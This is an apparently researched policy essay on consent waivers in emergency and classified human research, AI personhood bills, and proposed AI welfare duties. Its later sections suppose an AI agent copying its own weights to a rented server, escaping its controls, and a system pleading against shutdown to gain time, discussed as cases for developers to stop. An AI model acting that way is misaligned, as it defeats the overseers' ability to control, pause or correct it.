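The widows of the B-29 crash wanted facts about a harm that had already happened, whereas laws on medical research require disclosure before an experiment begins. Researchers must normally first explain the experiment to participants and get their informed consent, and an institutional review board (a committee of scientists and at least one outsider) must approve the plan. US law relaxes these duties for research on emergency treatment, where an unconscious patient can't consent, and once let agencies relax them for classified research.

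### When doctors may experiment without consent

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, began to allow some emergency trials without consent. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) called this a "narrow exception". Under the regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, published in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, a review board may approve such a trial only if a doctor who isn't involved in it agrees and the board documents that the trial meets these conditions:

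- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is necessary to find out what works.
- Patients are too ill to consent, treatment must start before researchers can get consent from a legal representative, and nobody can identify likely patients in advance.
- The treatment could directly benefit the patients, animal and other early studies support this, and the risks are reasonable.
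- Researchers could not practicably run the trial without the waiver.
- Researchers will try to reach each patient's legal representative while treatment can still work, and ask for consent. If they can only find another relative, they will ask whether that person objects.
- Somebody consults representatives of the communities the patients will come from.
- The public learns of the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before the trial starts, and of its results afterwards.
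- An independent committee monitors the data.

Researchers must tell the patient about the trial at the earliest feasible opportunity, or tell a representative or relative if the patient is still incapacitated. Whoever is told may end the patient's participation without penalty. If the patient dies before anyone is told, researchers should still inform the family where feasible.

The regulation also makes it hard for a sponsor to hide one board's refusal while seeking approval from another. A board that rejects a trial must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must promptly send them to the FDA and to every other board reviewing the same trial or a similar one. Boards must keep their findings for at least three years after the trial, and the FDA may inspect and copy them.

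The health department has an almost identical waiver for research that the FDA doesn't regulate, but it excludes prisoners, pregnant women and fetuses, according to UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*.

### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute over the rule concerns PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. Its maker, Northfield Laboratories, tested it on 714 badly injured patients at 29 American trauma centres, finishing in 2006. Ambulances rarely carried blood, so paramedics gave some patients PolyHeme and the others saline. In hospital, the saline group received donated blood as usual, while the PolyHeme group stayed on the substitute for up to 12 hours or until they had received six units. Residents could opt out by wearing a blue bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial.

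In 2006 three bioethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, argued in an open letter to the review boards that the hospital stage broke the rule, because patients in a hospital with a blood bank have a satisfactory treatment available. Northfield argued that donated blood can contribute to organ failure, so PolyHeme might be better even in hospital. That was a good reason to run a trial but a poor reason to run it without consent, since more than 90% of the patients who got the usual care survived, which makes it hard to call that care unsatisfactory.

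The other main criticism was about disclosure. In February 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an earlier trial of PolyHeme in surgical patients, in which 10 of the 81 people who received it had heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 who didn't. Northfield had shut that trial down in 2000 without publishing the results. It blamed the heart attacks on how doctors had managed patients' fluids. Communities near the 29 hospitals had therefore been consulted about PolyHeme without being able to look up its most worrying result.

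In the emergency trial, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the other patients died within 30 days. A gap of that size could be due to chance in a trial this small. If it was real, PolyHeme caused about one extra death for every 26 patients who received it. The FDA declined to approve it in 2009, and the company closed.

In 2008 Charles Natanson and colleagues pooled 16 trials of five blood substitutes, including PolyHeme, and found a 30% higher risk of death and almost three times the risk of a heart attack. Manufacturers objected that the products were too different to pool. The team also calculated that pooling the results available in 2000 would have revealed the heart risk, but outsiders couldn't have done so then because companies had left several trials unpublished.

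The rule's weak point is that the sponsor largely decides which risks the community hears about. The regulation requires disclosure of a trial's "risks", but doesn't expressly require publication of earlier trials in people. Adding that requirement would make a company give up some commercial secrecy, which seems fair in return for permission to experiment on people who haven't agreed.

### Why the radiation inquiry wanted firmer rules

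Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American atomic programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body excretes it. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The modern ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment would forbid such an order.

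The experiments became a national controversy after Eileen Welsome wrote about them in the *Albuquerque Tribune* in 1993 (FAS, *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE*, 2018). In January 1994 President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. In November 1996, about 50 years after the injections, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium.

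The October 1995 report of the committee (ACHRE) gave "a qualified yes" to the question of whether similar abuses could happen again, according to the American Institute of Physics. Some agencies could still waive consent for national security reasons, and many supervised themselves. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust* acknowledged that secret research on people remained lawful if it followed the Common Rule, a policy on human research that federal departments share. But ACHRE concluded that the rule's consent requirement was "not absolute" for secret work.

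The committee accepted that some secret research serves important national interests, so it didn't ask for a ban. It wanted such research to be a "rare event", with consent from every subject and approval by a panel made up entirely of outsiders with security clearances.

### What the 1997 memorandum required

Clinton responded on 27 March 1997 with a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). He told agencies to jointly propose changes to the Common Rule and to issue final rules within a year. The table compares the committee's recommendations and the memorandum with the Department of Energy's current order, *Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2019), last amended in November 2024.

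| | Committee, 1995 | Memorandum, 1997 | Energy department today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Always | Always | Board may waive it for listed kinds of minimal-risk research |
| Telling subjects that the project is classified | Always | Always, with an explanation | In the consent form, with an explanation |
| Naming the sponsoring agency | Always | Unless risk is minimal and the name could expose intelligence sources or methods | Same exception, at the sponsor's request, if the board finds no harm to subjects |
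| Review | Panel of cleared outsiders | Ordinary board with a cleared non-government member | Same as the memorandum |
| Final approval | The panel | Agency head, personally | A senior official, who decides whether to brief the Secretary |
| Records | Permanent | Permanent, according to its introduction | Permanent |

Clinton replaced the independent panel with a single outsider, who could easily be outvoted. To make up for this, the memorandum lets any board member appeal an approval, first to the agency head and then to the director of the White House science office. The director, a presidential appointee, can decide the case or convene a new board of cleared people from outside government.

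The memorandum's introduction contains a promise of permanent records, but its numbered provisions don't mention them. The energy department fills this gap by keeping signed classified consent forms in a secure place away from the researchers' office, and subjects must be told how to get a copy. Later inquiries depend on permanent records. In 1973 the CIA's director ordered staff to destroy the files on MKUltra, a programme in which the agency had given people LSD without their knowledge, and investigators never recovered most of the files.

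Volunteers for a secret study may also consent without knowing enough about it. One might agree to take a sedative, for example, without learning that the sponsor wants to use it in interrogations. The memorandum therefore requires the board to decide whether subjects need classified information to give valid consent. If they do, the researchers must recruit people who can receive it or change the study.

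### How much of it became binding

The joint rule doesn't seem to have been issued. The Common Rule still has no section on classified research, even after a major revision in 2017. One likely reason, which the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) described in the late 1990s, is that no single office had authority over the whole government. Every department had to adopt each change separately, which NBAC called "inevitably slower". A bill introduced in Congress in January 1997 would have denied federal support to classified research that lacked board review and created criminal penalties, but it didn't pass.

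The memorandum barred any agency that hadn't issued the new rules by March 1998 from conducting or supporting classified research on people. Read literally, this may have prohibited every such project since. Agencies could reply that their internal orders provide the same protection. Nobody is likely to test this in court, because the memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights.

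In January 2016, almost 19 years after the memorandum, the Department of Energy issued a notice, *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016), to ensure that it complied. *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the notice's main conditions, which included advance board approval and a ban on waiving consent. The current order has relaxed that ban.

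The relaxation is easy to defend for some minimal-risk research, such as analysing existing records, where asking thousands of people for permission might be impractical or reveal the project. But NBAC warned that behavioural and other non-medical studies can also lead to people losing their jobs or insurance, or even being imprisoned. When a study is secret, only insiders and one cleared outsider judge whether its risk is minimal.

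The Department of War, then called Defense, last changed its instruction on human research on 25 July 2025, according to Michigan State University. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Department of Defense (DoD) Regulations for Human Research* lists the conditions for classified studies. The full review board must consider each study and include at least one voting member who isn't a federal employee. The consent process must identify the research as classified and explain what that means for the subject. A member who disagrees with the board may appeal to the Secretary. These conditions resemble those in the department's 2011 rules, and it is unclear whether the 2025 change altered them.

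A statute, section 980 of title 10 of the United States Code, also bars the Defense Department from spending money on experiments on people without their informed consent or, if the research is meant to benefit them, that of a legal representative. The Secretary may waive this requirement to develop a medical product the armed forces need, but only if the research may directly benefit the subject. Officials can't relax the statute by amending an internal order, as the energy department did with its own rules.

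Since the 2017 revision, the Common Rule's definition of research has excluded authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions, "as determined by each agency". These activities fall outside the rule, and each agency largely decides for itself which ones qualify. In 2010 Physicians for Human Rights, a campaign group, alleged that CIA medical staff had experimented on prisoners by recording how they responded to harsh interrogation methods. The CIA denied it. Under the current wording, an agency could say that the staff were supporting an operation, and the requirements for consent and board review would not apply.

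### What outsiders can find out

The memorandum required the total number of classified projects, and of people in them, to be published each year in the Federal Register. In practice, the public has learned about the Department of Energy's projects through requests under the Freedom of Information Act. FAS obtained a list showing that about a dozen were under way in 2017, with names such as Tristan, Idaho Bailiff and Moose Drool. *From Blue Dragon to Woodstock*, by The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, counts ten for that fiscal year. The website waited seven years for the 2018 list, although the department began searching for it in March 2019.

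A code name doesn't show whether a project involves interviews or injections, or how many people take part. The totals Clinton asked for would have been more useful and no more dangerous. The department now sends a yearly summary to the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence or both. It leaves classified projects out of its database of human research. It also leaves out unclassified projects related to intelligence, which is more secrecy than the classification rules require.

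Reporting inside the department is much better. Its programme managers must be told of a serious adverse event immediately and of breaches of the rules within two business days, whereas California gives AI developers 15 days to report most incidents. But the department's reports go no further than officials who answer to the same Secretary as the researchers.

### Whether disclosure makes up for lost consent

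The FDA's emergency rule lets researchers enroll patients without their consent but requires more disclosure in return. Secrecy prevents that disclosure, so a classified study needs firmer limits on what researchers may do, beginning with a consent requirement that nobody can waive. The written rules for both kinds of research mostly follow this pattern. A classified study couldn't use the emergency rule at all, because its researchers would have to announce their plans to the community.

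Soldiers are an exception to the consent requirement. In the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA let the military give troops unapproved protective drugs without consent, and about 250,000 people took pyridostigmine, a pill intended to protect them from nerve gas. The military kept such poor records that researchers later struggled to establish who had taken what. Congress then gave the president alone the power to waive consent, for a particular military operation and on national security grounds. The FDA's rule for these waivers requires a public notice, but only as soon as is "consistent with classification requirements", so troops can lose the right to refuse before the public learns why.

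The emergency rule's disclosures did some good in the PolyHeme case, although they came late and left out too much. The bioethicists could object while the trial was still running because its design was public, and anyone can now compare the death rates. Nobody outside government can do either for Moose Drool. Limits on secret research therefore have to work without outside critics, yet the energy department could loosen its own limits by amending an order. A ban on waiving consent in classified research would be much more secure in a statute like section 980, with a narrow exception for existing records if Congress wanted one.

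### Federal animal laboratories

Animals can't consent, so their protection depends entirely on limits and inspection. Under the Animal Welfare Act, Department of Agriculture inspectors visit private and university laboratories and publish their reports. Federal laboratories, including military ones, must meet the same standards of care, but these inspectors don't normally visit them.

Each federal laboratory instead has its own committee, which includes a vet and somebody with no other connection to the laboratory. The committee inspects at least twice a year and reports problems to the head of the agency doing the research, who is responsible for correcting them and may grant exceptions to the inspection procedure. Military laboratories also need accreditation from a private body, which keeps its findings confidential. The public mostly gets yearly counts of animals, which omit most rats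 and mice because the act doesn't cover those bred for research.

The arrangement applies equally to a cancer laboratory and a weapons laboratory, so secrecy can't explain it. The Department of Agriculture has shown that outside inspection is workable. After the *New York Times* described neglect and suffering at one of its livestock research centres in 2015, the department opened its own research laboratories to its animal-welfare inspectors, whose reports are public. The government could give a few of those inspectors security clearances for classified laboratories, as it did for Nevada's environmental officials at Groom Lake. Any law that protected AI systems would also have to choose between outside inspectors and a committee that reports to the organisation's head.

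## Laws on the welfare of AI systems

No jurisdiction appears to impose a duty on anyone for an AI system's own sake. Laws that mention a chatbot's feelings protect the people who talk to it. For example, New York's governor signed an act on 28 October 2026 that bans companion chatbots from suggesting to children that they are real people with emotions, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). There is therefore no duty to report on AI welfare that a security exemption could limit.

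American legislators have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Several states have considered bills that deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Some of the bills also declare that AI isn't sentient, meaning that it has no feelings or other experiences.

### Where the state laws and bills stand

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts bills to deny AI legal personhood in 12 US states since 2022, and laws in four. AI was almost an afterthought in the first one. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), Tammy Nichols, the Idaho representative who introduced it, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

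| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids personhood for AI, animals, the environment and objects | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for interpreting state law | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" in the state code | Enacted April 2026 |
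| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2, then stalled |
| Ohio | Would declare AI "nonsentient" and deny it personhood | In committee |
| Missouri | Would declare AI "non-sentient" | Not enacted by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Would have declared AI not conscious and barred it from marrying | Apparently failed |
| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood | Announced September 2026 |

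Of the four enacted laws, only Idaho's and Utah's forbid the state from granting AI personhood, although AI Frontiers describes all four as bans. According to Liebman, North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed a general definition instead. Tennessee's act also only defines a word, according to FastDemocracy's summary. None of the four appears to declare that AI lacks consciousness.

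Oklahoma's bill was awaiting a floor vote on 21 April, the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). The bill has probably died, because by June its sponsor, Cody Maynard, was talking about reintroducing some of his ideas in new versions, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* reports that Thad Claggett, although he sponsors Ohio's bill and chairs the committee considering it, said on 9 November that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote. Ohio's lawmakers have until mid-December to pass the bill. In Kentucky, Adrielle Camuel wants her bill to stop people using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

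A ban on personhood wouldn't prevent a legislature from protecting AI systems. Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) shows that Idaho denies personhood to animals and AI in the same sentence, yet cruelty to animals is a crime there. A declaration like Ohio's would be a bigger obstacle. If state law treats every AI system as nonsentient "for all purposes", a later act that protects sentient systems will not cover any AI system until the legislature changes the declaration.

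Utah's ban could also conflict with a welfare law that gave AI systems rights of their own. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so a right not to be deleted might make an AI system a legal person. A duty on the developer that only the state could enforce probably wouldn't.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains a disclosure duty, but it is meant to protect people rather than AI systems. Owners or developers would have to notify "the relevant authorities" promptly after an incident that caused death, significant bodily harm or major property damage. This covers far more than California's SB 53, because it applies to any AI system and doesn't require $1 billion of damage. The bill has no security exemption, but it also doesn't specify the authority, a deadline in days or the contents of the notice.

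### The case for exclusion, and the case for waiting

Sponsors worry most about companies blaming their software. Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that the operator of a self-driving car might otherwise blame the car for a crash (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Claggett wants courts to hold the human responsible, and he also has a religious reason, the belief that only people are made in the image of God (Route Fifty, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025). The Tennessee sponsors had more practical concerns, including robots as chief executives and chatbots on election ballots (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

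AI Frontiers opposes these laws but makes a better argument for them than most of their sponsors do. An AI system that could own property, sign contracts and control companies might accumulate wealth and power to everyone else's detriment. If AI systems could also vote, a company could create as many voters as it wanted by copying software.

The liability argument is weaker, because denying personhood to a machine doesn't settle which human has to pay. Ohio's bill covers that in separate clauses, while California uses a single rule, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Maynard could have got most of what he wanted from a rule like this, which doesn't address consciousness.

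Critics of the bills disagree about whether AI should ever have legal status. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whose work AI Frontiers cites, argue that advanced AI agents with property would have something to lose and therefore a reason to obey the law. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on LessWrong, takes no firm position on personhood but objects to legislatures ruling on consciousness, since experts disagree about it and a statute can't change the facts. The essay also reports that many of the bills have nearly identical text and that specialists in AI or consciousness had little say in them.

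In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost objects that none of the laws has an end date or requires a scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost doesn't think those estimates make precautions necessary now. He wants the laws to expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or at least to require a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

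A legislature can repeal these laws at any time, but only if a majority cares about the subject. A sunset clause forces legislators to look at it again. Rost recommends Britain's standing committee on animal sentience as a model. Britain's act lists the kinds of animals it covers and lets ministers add others without a new act, which would suit AI quite well.

Rost also fears that these laws could discourage research, as the Dickey Amendment of 1996 did when it barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. Research funding fell by 96%. The comparison is weak, because Congress also cut $2.6 million from the agency's budget for gun-injury research that year, and the AI bills don't address research funding.

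The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has asked a court in Utah to strike down the state's law, arguing that the legislature may not settle questions for judges, such as whether an AI system has rights. If the group wins, Utah's judges could again consider that question, although no current system seems likely to persuade a judge that it does.

### An imaginary act with a Top Secret exemption

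The *Artificial Intelligence Securitization Act* is a rare attempt to write a national security exemption into a law about conscious AI. It has no legal force, and Congress has never considered it. The text is written as a federal bill and hosted on a Vanderbilt University server, with no named author. It funds a new agency from the 2066 fiscal year, cites a government report from 2064, and comes with a rival bill on the same subject. It may well be a teaching exercise, although nothing in the text confirms that.

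The act would make developing conscious AI a crime, with up to seven years in prison. A new agency in the Department of Justice, the Digital Technology Enforcement Administration, would decide which systems are "sufficiently conscious" to be covered, but the draft gives it no test for this. Owners of conscious systems would have to report them and then alter them within 90 days so that they are no longer conscious. If an owner couldn't do this, the agency would deactivate the system and pay the owner its market value.

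The defence and homeland security departments could petition the agency for exemptions case by case. This is better than a self-judging exemption, and much better than the EU's scope exclusion for national security, because someone outside the department that wants the system must approve the exemption. But the agency answers to the same president as the departments, and the draft provides for no appeal or later review.

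The standard is confused because it combines two different tests. Under the first, a petition must show a clear benefit to national security or to American "global security interests" that no alternative could credibly provide. This would be fairly demanding if "global security interests" weren't so broad. The draft then requires the agency to apply intermediate scrutiny, a test that courts use for laws that treat men and women differently. A measure passes that test if it substantially serves an important government interest, so many projects with good alternatives would pass. Neither test requires the agency to consider what might happen to the conscious system.

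Under the draft, every petition would be Top Secret unless the petitioner chose otherwise. Unlike current classification rules, the draft requires no finding that disclosure could cause damage and sets no end date for the secrecy. It doesn't require anyone to publish the number of exemptions, even though a yearly count, like the one President Clinton wanted for classified research on people, would reveal very little.

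The exemption may not work, because it applies to the ban on development but not to the order to make existing systems unconscious. Under a literal reading, the Department of Defense could build a conscious system with permission, but would then have to report it within 60 days and alter it within another 90.

The rival bill in the same document, the AI Protection Act, would make it a crime, with a maximum sentence of three years, to deactivate, torture or unlawfully confine a conscious system "maliciously or through gross negligence". The bill exempts the military and the police from its workplace-safety rules for AI systems, without requiring them to petition, but not from this offence. They hardly need an exemption from it, because an engineer who shuts down a dangerous system in good faith is neither malicious nor grossly negligent. A requirement of fault seems a neater way to protect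 emergency action than a security exemption, since nobody has to keep anything secret to rely on it.

### Research principles and voluntary practice

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for organisations that study AI consciousness. Under the knowledge-sharing principle, each organisation should have a transparent protocol for sharing information with the public, other researchers and the authorities, but should withhold information that would help irresponsible people create conscious systems that they might mistreat or that might cause harm.

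This security exemption is unusual because it would protect AI systems as well as people. The reason for it is sound, since a paper that identified which design features make a system conscious would also show how to build one. However, the limit seems to apply to all three audiences, and the organisation itself decides who is irresponsible. A legislature that adopted the principle should let organisations withhold such details from the public but not from the authorities.

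Among developers, Anthropic has done the most in practice on AI welfare. Starting with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it has published welfare assessments in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The first assessment described the model's tendency to avoid harmful tasks and its apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic warned that it didn't know whether the model had any experiences. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence of experience because training shapes what it says. In August 2025 the company let two models end conversations with persistently abusive users.

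In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of those it uses significantly inside the company, for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes an exception to the promise about weights for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement.

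"Extreme cases" could also include a security emergency, and Anthropic would decide whether one existed. The promise does not cover experimental models that the company never released or used much. Developers are most likely to find dangerous behaviour in these models, so Anthropic could delete one after a test revealed such behaviour without breaking the promise. None of the three American state acts requires developers to publish welfare findings, so a company could leave out a troubling one without marking a redaction.

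### Stopping a system that might have interests

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent with long-term memory, and the developer's monitoring software shows that the agent is copying its own weights to a rented server. Nobody knows whether the agent has interests that the developer could harm, but someone has to stop it within minutes.

The developer has four options. It can isolate the agent by cutting off its tools and network access, or pause it by stopping the computation and keeping everything in storage. It can retrain the agent, which changes the weights, or delete it, which destroys every copy.

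| Step | How urgent it can be | Can the developer undo it? | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Minutes | Yes | Act first and report within 72 hours |
| Pause | Minutes | Yes, if it saves the memory and the task in progress | Act first and report within 72 hours |
| Retrain | Days, once engineers know the cause | Only if it keeps the earlier version | Save a copy, then act and report |
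| Delete | Rarely urgent after a pause | No | Wait for an outside reviewer |

Engineers would probably isolate the agent first and pause it soon afterwards. If the agent can suffer, isolation could be worse for it than a pause, because an isolated agent keeps running, while a paused one performs no computation and so presumably experiences nothing. A long isolation therefore needs a better reason, such as observing how the agent behaves, than a long pause does.

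Retraining can usually wait a few days, because a paused agent isn't doing any damage. The developer would be unwise to start earlier anyway, since it doesn't yet know what went wrong.

The copy on the rented server is a harder case. If it is already running, the developer or the server's owner may have to delete it at once. They should save its memory first if they can do so safely. If they can't, only what the copy learned after it left is lost, because the original weights still exist. The developer should still report this as a deletion.

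Security can also be a reason to delete the original weights, because nobody can steal deleted weights. In most cases the developer could instead encrypt them, store them offline and give half of the key to another organisation. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 4 terabytes, which would cost about $100 a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage at $25 a terabyte. Secure storage costs more, but still very little compared with training such a model.

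An outside reviewer would decide within, say, 14 days whether to delete the agent's weights, which would stay in storage until then. The reviewer would need to read the whole record, including how the agent escaped its controls. The developer could withhold the details of the escape from the public and publish only the date, the step the developer took, the general reason and whether a copy survives. In an emergency, a state should order only a pause and leave any deletion to the same review.

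### Would welfare duties make AI less safe?

Engineers who fear prosecution under a welfare law may hesitate to shut down a dangerous AI system. A system that had learned to plead against being shut down could also use the law to gain time. Developers confine models, deceive them in tests, monitor them constantly and alter them when they misbehave. Many of these safety techniques would be hard to defend if the models had interests, as Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims discuss in *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025).

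In an emergency, the steps that stop the danger are reversible and need nobody's permission. Only deletion has to wait, but by then the system is no longer running, and investigators need a saved copy anyway. A statute should also state that a system's own objections never delay a pause.

The objection is much stronger for ordinary safety work. Developers alter models thousands of times during training, and requiring a reviewer to approve each change would halt the work. Deceptive tests are probably the best way to find out whether a model behaves well when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. A first welfare law should therefore exempt training and testing, and cover only the permanent deletion of models that a developer has released or used widely. This would leave most possible mistreatment outside the law, which is a real drawback if some of these systems can suffer.

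A welfare law could also give developers a new excuse for secrecy. A company might refuse to hand over a model's memory by claiming that reading it would violate the model's privacy. The Regulatory Review notes that some critics already suspect companies of talking about consciousness to avoid oversight. The law should provide that a system's welfare is never a reason to withhold anything from a regulator.

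Some sceptics of AI welfare hold that consciousness requires a living body, so no computer program can have interests, however convincingly it talks about them. On that view, developers owe nothing to their models, and a reviewer who considers a model's interests is wasting time that could go to people. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued in an August 2025 essay that the illusion of consciousness is dangerous because people will campaign for the rights of machines that only seem conscious. He wants developers to avoid creating that impression.

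Nobody can currently prove the sceptics wrong. Their argument is a strong reason not to give AI systems rights that compete with people's, but a weaker reason not to require a copy and a record, which cost little and which investigators need even if the system feels nothing. A legislature that accepted the sceptics' view could keep those two duties on safety grounds and drop the reviewer.
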